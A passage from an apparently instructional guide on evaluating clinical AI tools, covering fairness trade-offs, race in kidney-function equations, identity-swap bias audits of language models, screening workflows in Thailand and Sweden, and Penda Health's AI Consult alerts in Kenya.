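If a group is too small to assess even with a longer silent trial or pooled data, the committee can still approve a pilot in which clinicians check every case in that group, provided the harm from a missed case is low enough. The committee should record the result for that group as unknown, because readers would tend to assume that someone had checked the group if the report left it out.

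### When two measures of fairness conflict

Even with plenty of data, a tool can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. One reasonable criterion is that a flag should mean the same thing for everyone, so PPV should be equal across groups. Another is that patients with the same true condition should have the same chance of being flagged. This requires both sensitivity and the false-positive rate (FPR, the share of well patients whom the tool flags) to be equal across groups.

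The first demand is part of what Loftus, Russell and colleagues call calibration in their 2018 paper *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. The second is known as equalised odds. The conflict between them became well known through COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. The news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS violated equalised odds, and Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the score was calibrated. Both claims can be true, and two research teams later proved that no score can satisfy both conditions outside special cases such as perfect prediction or equal base rates.

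The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, another name for prevalence. The tool correctly flags a share of the group equal to sensitivity × p. For every correct flag, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false ones. Multiplying the two gives the false flags as a share of the whole group, and dividing by the share who are well, 1 − p, gives:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × sensitivity

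If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity, the only thing left that can differ is p, and the group with the higher base rate must have the higher FPR. For a tool with a PPV of 40% and a sensitivity of 70% in both groups, it works out like this:

| Per 1,000 patients | Group A, base rate 10% | Group B, base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 70 | 140 |
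| Wrongly flagged | 105 | 210 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | about 12% | about 26% |

A well patient in group B is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as a well patient in group A. If the tool had a sensitivity of 70% and group A's FPR in both groups, it would wrongly flag only 93 people in group B. The PPV there would then be 60%, compared with 40% in group A, so a flag would mean something different in each group. Better engineering can shrink these differences, but it can't remove them all while the tool makes mistakes and the base rates differ.

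The committee therefore has to choose which error rate it most wants to equalise across groups, and that depends on what follows a flag. In care management, a false flag takes some of a nurse's time, while a missed patient may go a year without help, so equal sensitivity for equally ill patients seems the better choice. If a tool flags people as likely to misuse opioids, a false flag could leave someone in pain, so a large gap in the false positive rate between groups would be hard to accept. If doctors will read the score as a probability and weigh it against other evidence, the score needs to be calibrated in every group.

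The committee should record its choice of fairness measure before anyone sees the results, as with the pass marks for a local test. Otherwise, members who dislike a product can pick a measure that makes it look unfair.

The base rates also need checking. Group B's 20% might mean its members are ill more often, or that doctors test them more often. Loftus and colleagues point out that neither definition prevents a tool from preserving a bias already in the outcome data. A cost model could satisfy any of these conditions for cost and still pass over patients who are ill.

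### Who receives the benefit, and what to change

A score is only one step towards enrolment in the programme, and staff might correct a biased score or make it worse. Obermeyer and colleagues could check this because doctors decided many of the enrolments. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same number of patients from each score band but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. If it had instead picked the patients in each band with the most predicted chronic conditions, the figure would have been 26.9%.

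The doctors saw information about each patient alongside the score, but this made little difference to the racial mix. That result is evidence against the common defence that a weak tool is acceptable because a clinician makes the final decision. A reviewer should ask what information the clinician will have that the model lacks, and whether the clinician will have time to use it.

The trace should continue past enrolment to the help patients receive. If the nurses phone during working hours and only in English, some groups can still get less care even when selection is equal. Stanford's reviewers raised a similar concern about whether PAD screening would reach its intended groups. The pilot should at least count the patients in each group who were eligible, flagged, contacted and helped.

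The remedy depends on which step failed. If the label is wrong, the developer should change it, and the 84% reduction suggests that this can be fairly cheap. If a group is missing from the data, a new label won't help, and the hospital needs more data or a narrower use case. If the score is sound but fewer people in one group get the help, the money is better spent on interpreters or evening calls than on the model. Setting a different threshold for each group can equalise sensitivity, but treating patients differently by race or sex raises legal questions about discrimination. After any remedy, someone has to repeat the measurements, because fixing one gap can open another.

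### Should race be an input?

The care-management algorithm was unfair even though it did not use race. Other inputs can carry much of the same information, and the main problem here was the label, the outcome the algorithm was trained to predict. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) includes a comment from an academic organisation about SOFA, a score of organ failure that also leaves out race. The organisation cited studies in which SOFA predicted deaths inaccurately for Black and White patients, in a way that could divert resources from Black patients. A hospital still needs to record race, even if the model doesn't use it, so that it can compare racial groups.

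Whether a model should use race directly is a separate dispute, and the best-known example is the estimation of kidney function. Laboratories use the level of creatinine, a waste product from muscle, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. An equation introduced in 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher measured kidney function on average than other participants with the same creatinine level.

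Opponents point to the multiplier's effect on individual patients. In the United States, an adult can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when estimated kidney function falls to 20 millilitres per minute or below, adjusted for body size. A patient with an estimate of 18 would qualify, but a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood result would not, because the multiplier would raise the estimate to 20.9. Race is also a social category, so it is a crude stand-in for whatever biological or social differences affect creatinine, and the equation offered no sensible way to classify someone with one Black parent. In 2021, a task force of US kidney organisations recommended an equation without race, and the national transplant network later barred hospitals from using race-based estimates.

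The argument for keeping race is about accuracy. Inker and colleagues, who published the replacement equation in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021, compared several versions with directly measured kidney function. The 2009 equation overestimated function in Black participants by a median of 3.7 units. Deleting the race multiplier changed this to an underestimate of 7.1. The new equation underestimates function by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimates it by 3.9 in everyone else. An estimate that is too low also does harm, because a doctor may give too little of a cancer drug, stop a useful diabetes medicine or turn down a willing kidney donor.

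Both sides describe real errors but disagree about which ones matter more. For kidney function, measuring a second substance in the blood, cystatin C, partly resolves the problem. Equations that combine it with creatinine and omit race are more accurate and have smaller differences between the groups, although the extra test costs money.

According to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (2023), an American Thoracic Society panel also decided that year that clinicians should no longer consider race when interpreting lung function, because lung disease was going undiagnosed in Black patients.

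When a proposed model uses race as an input, reviewers can ask what race stands in for, whether the hospital could measure that directly, and which patients would cross a treatment threshold if the developer removed race. They should also see the model's errors in each group with and without race. If the developer removes race, the model needs refitting, because deleting the race term from a finished equation gave the worst result for Black participants in the kidney study.

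### Swapping a patient's identity in a language model

A language model takes free-text notes as input, so a developer cannot exclude race by removing one variable. A note may mention the patient's race, housing or sexuality, or just include a name. Testers therefore write many versions of the same case that differ only in the patient's identity, and check whether the model's answer changes. They also include a version with no identifying details as a control.

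This test has the advantage of not requiring a known correct answer. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, notes that human triage decisions are biased, so a model that agreed with them perfectly would have the same bias. The flip rate, the share of answers that change after a swap, doesn't depend on those decisions.

Omar, Soffer and colleagues published the best-known test in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and no further tests more often for those described as low-income.

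The researchers also compared the answers with a baseline from physicians. The models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for cases labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that for some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. The main differences remained after correction for the number of comparisons. Instructions in the prompt helped only partly, reducing bias in 67% of cases for one model, GPT-4o, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

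Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, ran 500 cases through GPT-5 and found no improvement in bias over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, while GPT-4o recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

Results from 2026 are more mixed. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini on dental X-rays and found that the direction of the effects depended on the model. For example, Claude gave Black patients a worse outlook, while identity didn't affect GPT-5.4's outlook. A hospital therefore can't assume that a result for one company's model applies to another's.

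Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found much less bias. In their larger study, they tested 17 models on pain cases that varied the patient's race (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian) and sex. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, and others only implied them through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction across the whole study. Six were significant when they corrected within each model, and in all six the model gave a Black patient a higher pain rating or more opioids than a White man.

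These findings are less contradictory than they look. Young and Matthews did not test homelessness, income or sexuality, which account for many of the differences that Omar and colleagues found. They asked the models for short answers about pain in a fixed format, and the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models they tested were smaller or older. On 50 cases written by a clinician, they found that the differences in pain ratings were probably all within about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, but they could not rule out differences of up to 16 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid.

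Their paper is most useful to a hospital for its method, which compares changing the patient's identity with rerunning the same prompt. A language model can give different answers to an identical prompt, so some changes in its answers have nothing to do with identity. One small model, ministral-3, changed its pain rating in 35% of pairs when the researchers reran the same prompt. Without that baseline, a tester who swapped identities between runs might have mistaken the instability for severe bias. Across the larger study, changing the patient's identity altered answers more often than rerunning the prompt did, by a median of only half a percentage point.

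The choice of names can also skew a bias test. Another model, gemma3, seemed to rate pain lower for White men than for every other group. The researchers had used two names for each group, and most of the gap came from unusually low ratings for one White man, Greg Baker. The other, Todd Walsh, got ratings similar to everyone else's. If the researchers had used only one name per group, they might have mistaken the model's response to a single name for a racial difference.

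The settings mattered more than the patient's identity. For the same White male patient, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models. Two copies of gemma3, one compressed to run on a local computer and the other on a commercial service, differed by about 25 percentage points. A vendor's audit of one version is therefore weak evidence about another, and the hospital should test the exact version, prompt and settings it plans to use.

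The direction of a change matters as much as the flip rate, because a patient whom a model wrongly rates as less urgent may wait too long. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added one background detail at a time, such as a need for an interpreter or a lack of insurance, to children's emergency cases. The prompt told all ten models to ignore such details, and the researchers counted separately how often the models then treated the child as more urgent or less urgent. Larger models and models trained on medical text were not consistently more stable, but additional training on triage cases reduced how often one small model's answers changed from 16% to 5%.

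Suppose a hospital tests a triage assistant on 200 of its own de-identified notes. The assistant's urgency rating changes in 16 notes when the hospital reruns the same prompt, and in 22 when the hospital changes the patient from a man to a woman. The six extra changes could be chance. But if the assistant rated the woman less urgent in 18 of those 22 notes and more urgent in only four, the hospital would have good reason to stop and investigate. If the 22 were split evenly, the hospital would have evidence that the tool is unstable but no clear sign of bias.

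Some changes are appropriate. Age and sex alter the likely causes of abdominal pain, and a homeless patient may need a different discharge plan. *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers* (2026) describes a model that sorts messages from people with HIV. Adding race and gender changed 19% of its answers about what was keeping patients from their medication, and 65% of those changes were to a category for social circumstances. The researchers suggest that this shift may be an appropriate response to stigma, but it could equally reflect a stereotype, since the message itself had not changed. Before seeing the results, clinicians should decide which changes they would accept, because afterward they may find a reason to excuse each one.

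Identity-swap tests do not replace subgroup analysis on real patients. The care-management algorithm did not use race as an input, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed any score, and the algorithm would have passed the test.

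## Eye screening in Thailand and breast screening in Sweden: where does the output enter the workflow?

A model with sound labels that works equally well for every group of patients can still cause trouble in a clinic, depending largely on who receives its output and what they are doing at the time. Two image-reading tools, both tested in large prospective studies, were used at different points in the screening process. In Thailand, a nurse received the result from Google's tool for diabetic eye disease while the patient waited. In Sweden, software scored mammograms before radiologists read them, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

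### Thai clinics before the tool

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and it can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand's health ministry wants to screen 60% of people with diabetes, but a 2017 report cited in *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography* put coverage at around 50%. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

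Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, describe how screening worked without AI. A nurse photographed the patient's eyes and looked at the photos first. Most nurses felt able to tell whether there was disease but not how severe it was, so an ophthalmologist, usually elsewhere, decided who needed an examination. Nurses emailed several weeks' worth of normal-looking photos at a time and typically got an answer one to two weeks later. They sent some of the worrying ones by instant message and usually waited days. In all, a patient could wait up to ten weeks for a result.

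Google's system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, with an accuracy of more than 90%. The clinical need was real and the model performed well, so reviewers who checked only those two points would have approved the proposal.

Besides speed, some nurses wanted to learn from the system's readings. Several wanted evidence to show doctors who dismissed their assessments, and one told the researchers, "They don't believe us."

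### Rejected photos and slow uploads

Google's researchers visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces over eight months (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). They watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses about the work.

Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a set standard. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. *AI in the "Real World"* (Okolo, 2020) adds that clinics lacked rooms where staff could take good photos. Nurses retook the photos or tried to edit them, which made each visit longer.

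The one-fifth figure is a share of images, but a clinic has to plan for patients. Suppose a nurse takes one photo of each eye and the system rejects 20% of photos. If bad photos always come in pairs, 20% of patients will have a rejection. If rejections are independent between eyes, 36% will have at least one (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). The true share is probably between the two, because a bright room affects both photos but a blink may spoil only one.

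Under the original protocol, patients whose photos were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. MIT Technology Review reported that the trip was hard on anyone who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were especially frustrated when they thought the rejected photo showed a healthy eye.

The nurses may have been wrong about some of those eyes. According to *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, about half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease, which is why screening programmes typically refer them. Human readers in that study also disagreed about image quality, calling between 3% and 27% of images ungradable. The Thai rejection rate was high but within this range. The bigger problem was that patients automatically had to travel when their images were rejected.

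Google's team changed that step so that an eye specialist would first look at the rejected image alongside the patient's medical records, and refer the patient only if necessary. This spared some patients a trip and did not require a new model, but it took up the time of specialists, whose workload the tool was supposed to reduce.

A tool can also abstain because it is uncertain, even when the image is clear. *Deep-learning model achieved high diagnostic performance for diabetic macular edema detection* (Cheng, 2026) describes a model that detects swelling in the central retina and flags uncertain cases for specialist review. Its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity were all above 90% in a working screening programme. A reviewer should ask how many cases such a tool flags, and whether the accuracy figures include them. If a tool abstains on the hardest 20% of cases and gets 95% of the rest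 right, it gives a correct answer for only 76% of patients.

Slow internet connections also delayed screening. The system processed images in the cloud, and each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours. With one photo per eye, uploading those patients' 20 images at the usual speed would take 20 to 30 minutes. Retakes, outages or an even slower connection probably explain much of the remaining time, so speeding up the uploads alone might have helped less than a vendor expected.

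One proposed answer is to do the first reading inside the clinic. *A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) tests a small local model that sends only suspicious images to a larger model in the cloud, so an outage would hold up fewer patients. But the test was run on an existing set of images, not in a working clinic, and any case the small model misses never reaches the larger one.

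Okolo argues that the problems arose because the developers did not understand how the clinics already worked, and that nurses and patients could have warned them before deployment. Google's researchers recommend fieldwork before widespread deployment, the stage at which they did their own. Okolo's earlier timing is better for a hospital. The poor light, slow internet and long journeys all existed before the AI arrived, and a visitor could have found them by observing and timing the clinics' work, without putting any patients through the system. It would have been harder to foresee that nurses would try to edit rejected photos.

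### The accuracy results and the years since

Two years later, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reported how well the system had read images from 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national programme. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who checked every image as a safeguard. Specificity was almost the same, at 95.4% for the system and 95.5% for the specialists.

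These results do not show that the workflow had been fixed. The study screened patients from December 2018 to March 2020 and is probably the one Beede's team worked alongside. The model seems to have read images well while the clinics were struggling with it. The study also excluded patients whose eyes could not be photographed, so its accuracy figures do not cover them.

Yuan and Lee (2022) noted in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary published with the study, that the study had not defined the workflow for routine use. They also noted that it had compared the system with retina specialists, although the programme's existing graders are not retina specialists and might do worse as a second check. They added that no one had shown that patients who got their result on the spot were more likely to go to a specialist.

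A trial in Tanzania tested that last point. It included 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, half of whom had AI-supported screening. Among those with disease that needed a referral, 35.9% of the AI group saw a specialist within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group, according to LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). Those who went did so after an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 days in the standard group, according to a Chinese news report on the trial, 焦作网's *AI辅助筛查有助于糖尿病患者及时接受眼科诊疗* (2026). The researchers think part of the reason was that an immediate result let staff advise the patient face to face, whereas patients in the standard group often got a phone call weeks later.

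This is good evidence for giving the result while the patient is still in the room, which was also the plan in Thailand. But the idea has limits, since nearly two-thirds of the patients who needed a specialist still had not seen one after eight weeks.

In March 2026, *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reported that Google's tool had been used for more than a million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia, up from the 200,000 reported in Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*. It says patients can get a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. It gives no separate total for Thailand and no current rejection rate, so it is unclear how far the early problems have gone away.

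The Thai government also aims to expand screening from two million people to four million. On November 6, 2026, the health ministry signed an agreement with the drug company Bayer towards that goal, which includes AI retinal screening, according to the Thai news site Sanook (2026).

Finding doctors for the people who are referred may be the hardest part, and a faster reading doesn't help a patient who then waits a year to be seen. In the 2022 study, 2,412 patients (31.5%) needed a referral because of retinopathy, poor eyesight or ungradable images. At that rate, screening two million more people would produce 630,000 more referrals, or over 3,000 for each of the 200 retinal specialists counted in 2020. Other ophthalmologists could see many of these patients, and the rate may well be lower among people who are screened regularly.

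### Which Swedish mammograms get a second reader

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with AI-supported reading, randomly assigning about 106,000 women to one or the other between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

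In the AI group, the software scored each examination for cancer risk. One radiologist read the lower-scoring examinations, and two read the higher-scoring ones. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. A radiologist still read every examination, so a low score could not clear a woman by itself.

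AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that earlier results from the trial showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. If standard screening takes two readings per examination, a 44% cut leaves an average of 1.12, so about one examination in eight still had a second reader.

Saving this work would not be worthwhile if the programme missed more cancers, so the researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the rate with AI was not worse by more than a margin set in advance, and it did. The table combines the published results with figures calculated from them.

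| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 (calculated) | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, with or without cancer (calculated) | about 21 | about 20 |

The interval cancer rates come from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 82 women had interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 11 between counts of that size.

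The rise in sensitivity needs careful reading, because of how the measure works here:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Some may have been slow-growing tumours that the next screening round would have found, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those leads to needless treatment. Gommers and colleagues also found fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics, which suggests that at least some of the extra detection was useful. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity in women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without.

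The result depends on the workflow it came from. In a country where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, there is no second reading to remove, so the case for the same software would have to rest on detection alone. Using the score to skip human reading altogether would be a different use case, which this trial couldn't support.

### Drawing the workflow map

The differences between the two programmes suggest five questions to ask about any proposed tool.

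| Question | Thailand | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Who captures the input? | A busy nurse, often in poor light | Screening staff, who already take mammograms for radiologists to read |
| Who sees the output, and when? | The nurse, while the patient waits | The radiologists, when they read the images |
| What do they do next? | Refer the patient or not | Read the examination, alone or with a colleague, and decide whether to recall the woman |
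| What happens if the tool fails or abstains? | At first, a referral to another clinic; later, a specialist checked the image before any referral | Two radiologists can read the examination, as they did before |
| Is there capacity for referrals? | About 315 referrals per 1,000 patients, with few specialists | About 21 recalls per 1,000 women, one more than without AI |

The fourth row probably explains most of the difference in how smoothly the two programmes ran. When the Thai system gave no result, the patient bore the consequences. If the Swedish software stopped working for a day, the programme could return to its old method, and the women being screened would not notice. This fallback requires enough radiologists, so a hospital that plans to cut posts once the tool is running should say how it would cope with an outage.

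Using the output at a different point in the workflow can remove a problem without changing the model much. Another study in Thailand, *Risk Stratification for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Order Using Deep Learning*, used photos from four centres to predict which patients with mild or no retinopathy would get worse. Staff then scheduled the next round of screening, about a year later, in order of predicted risk. A slow upload hardly matters there because nobody is waiting in the clinic for the result.

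Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a third design, from England. An evaluation of 20,258 screening episodes found that software could replace the first human grader at an acceptable cost. A person would review every case the software marked as positive and, as a quality check, a random 10% of the negatives. This would save more labour than the Swedish arrangement, but no person would look at the other 90% of the negatives. If the software missed 20 cases among 10,000 negatives, the random check would include about two of them, so it could take months to notice that performance had slipped.

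The map should also record how the output reaches people. A result can stay in a list until someone opens it, or it can interrupt a clinician during a visit, as in the Kenyan clinics that tried AI Consult.

### What a visit can find that a form cannot

A proposal form for the Thai project could have been accurate and still missed nearly all of this. A manager could truthfully have confirmed that the clinic had a camera, a room and an internet connection. The developer could have written that patients with ungradable images would be referred to an ophthalmologist, which sounds cautious but leaves out how long patients would have to travel.

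Official procedures can also differ from what staff do. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* (Limwattanayingyong, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2020) describes a national programme in which trained regional graders decide who needs a referral. But the nurses Beede and colleagues observed sent their photos to ophthalmologists by email and instant message. A workflow map based on the national protocol might have left out both the weeks photos spent waiting in a batch and the faster route nurses had made for urgent cases.

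The visit should include the busiest session of the week. The observer notes when each patient arrives and leaves, how long each step takes, how often staff repeat a photo or a measurement, and what else they are doing at the time. These timings are also better than a manager's estimates as inputs for a simulation of staff capacity like the one at Stanford.

The observer can estimate the rejection rate before the tool affects anyone. Thai clinics were already taking photos of patients' eyes, so a team could have collected 200 ordinary ones and run them through the system without showing staff the results. Nurses who see dozens of patients an hour could take that many in a morning or two. If the system rejected 40, the estimated rate would be 20%, give or take about six percentage points. The photos should come from several clinics because lighting varies between them, and using only the best-equipped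 site would make the estimate too low.

The observer can then check the fallback steps by asking staff to act out a morning without a connection and seeing whether they know whom to call, where to write things down and who contacts the patients later. For referrals, the observer can phone the receiving clinic and ask for its next free appointment. If the clinic can take 15 new patients a week and the tool would send 40, the queue grows by 25 a week, or 1,300 a year, however accurate the tool is.

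Observation has limits because people often work more carefully when watched, and an observer can't see the workflow that the tool will create. After the Thai fieldwork, Google's team began to hold workshops at future sites, where nurses, camera operators and retinal specialists designed the new workflow together and looked for obstacles. *Planning an artificial intelligence diabetic retinopathy screening program* describes similar work in primary care, in which staff contributed to protocols, teaching materials and workflows. Once a hospital has the observer's notes, it could hold a similar workshop in an afternoon or two.

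The finished map should name a person or team for every step. If a step has none, the committee can send the proposal back. The committee should look first at the patients who get no result, because a developer's accuracy figures may leave them out.

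## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: when should a tool interrupt?

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried two versions of an AI tool called AI Consult. The first gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. The second checks every visit and interrupts if it finds a serious problem. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years, spend a year as supervised interns and then diagnose and prescribe independently.

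Penda built the tool with the company that supplies its record software. Both versions send the visit notes, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model.

### Why Penda stopped waiting for clinicians to ask

Penda introduced the button in February 2024. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians mostly pressed it for difficult cases and often skipped it when a case looked familiar. This weakens it as a safety check, because clinicians who are confident but wrong see no reason to press it.

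Even when clinicians asked for advice, they often changed nothing. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which a clinician had used the button, and in 62% of them the clinician made no changes in response. The clinician's original notes raised a safety concern in 547 visits, and the advice helped remove or reduce the risk in 118 of these (22%). The physicians also judged 115 of the tool's responses (7.8%) to be potentially harmful, and clinicians at least partly followed 67 of those (58%).

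Clinicians may have seemed to prefer bad advice because they could often follow it by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually meant changing the plan. When the researchers reviewed the most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's own quality team had earlier scored 99 responses and found none harmful. At the rate the physicians found, about eight of them would have been harmful, so the two groups were probably using different standards. If a proposal reports an internal audit with no unsafe outputs, a reviewer should ask who scored the outputs and what they counted as unsafe.

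### What triggers a check and what each colour demands

The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs a check whenever the clinician fills in and leaves the record's field for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication. The software sends the model everything written so far, and the model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

Green appears as a tick and requires no action. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged. In one case, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole to a 17-month-old with diarrhoea, even though a stool test had found no parasites. The clinician removed the drug after a red alert that it was not indicated.

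Penda put local knowledge into the prompt rather than retraining the model on Kenyan data. The prompt describes the clinics, summarises the relevant guidelines and gives examples of what should get each colour. The button version had no such guidelines, and some of its mistakes show why local detail matters. It read "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although saturation is normally lower at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

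Even with the guidelines in the prompt, clinicians asked for better coverage of Kenyan guidance on meningitis and heart attacks. One complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

### Finding the right moment

Penda first considered running checks only when the patient was about to go to the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, that was too late, because clinicians had often already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Checking each time the clinician left a field solved this, but acknowledging a red alert also counted as leaving a field. It could therefore set off a check of half-written notes and produce another red alert, so engineers had to exclude acknowledgements from the triggers.

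Penda also had to adjust the alert thresholds. It wanted a red alert for missing vital signs, since clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. But the model also gave red alerts for missing details of the patient's history. Recording those details was reasonable, but recording all of them would have changed the clinics' workflow too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It added the yellow bell for less serious problems, and the green tick because clinicians were pausing to see whether an alert was coming.

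Some problems appeared only after launch. Penda treated the first month, from January 30 to February 28, 2025, as an induction period, and its staff watched clinicians at every clinic. They found that responses had slowed because so many people were using the tool at once, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also revised the prompt so that the tool would stop asking for tests the clinics didn't have. Some clinicians were writing their notes after the patient had left to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to write the notes during the visit.

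An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit during that month. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending that the clinician reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. A silent trial would have counted those alerts as successes, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the software did not yet display red alerts reliably or record whether clinicians had acknowledged them.

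### Measuring whether anyone acts

Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. For the other half, the software ran the same checks but hid the results. This let Penda compare the two groups on what it called the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the record was red. The hidden checks showed what this rate would be without visible alerts.

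At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were making little difference. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts and found that most were good, so the problem was getting clinicians to act on them. From March, they discussed real cases in training sessions, appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to help colleagues, and showed clinicians how their own rates compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who did not.

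The share of visits with any part rated red on its first check also fell, from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the comparison group. Clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them. They may also have learned to write notes that were less likely to be rated red, since by the end their notes had a median length of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the comparison group.

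Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool during the induction month and 13% lower afterwards. For diagnostic errors, the reduction grew from 6% to 16%. The margins of error overlap, and the faster responses and the coaching came close together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Still, a proposal form completed in January would have described the same clinics, staff and model in both periods. A committee could not have learned from a "yes" beside "fits the workflow" that clinicians would leave so many alerts unresolved in February, or what would fix it.

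### The 2025 study's results

Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, although the two groups they compared add up to 39,579. The tool was available to 57 clinicians and not to the other 49. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group each came from. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

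The main results, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, are relative reductions:

relative reduction = (error rate without the tool − error rate with it) ÷ error rate without the tool

The error rates below are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided |
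|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 5.5 points | 16% | 18 |
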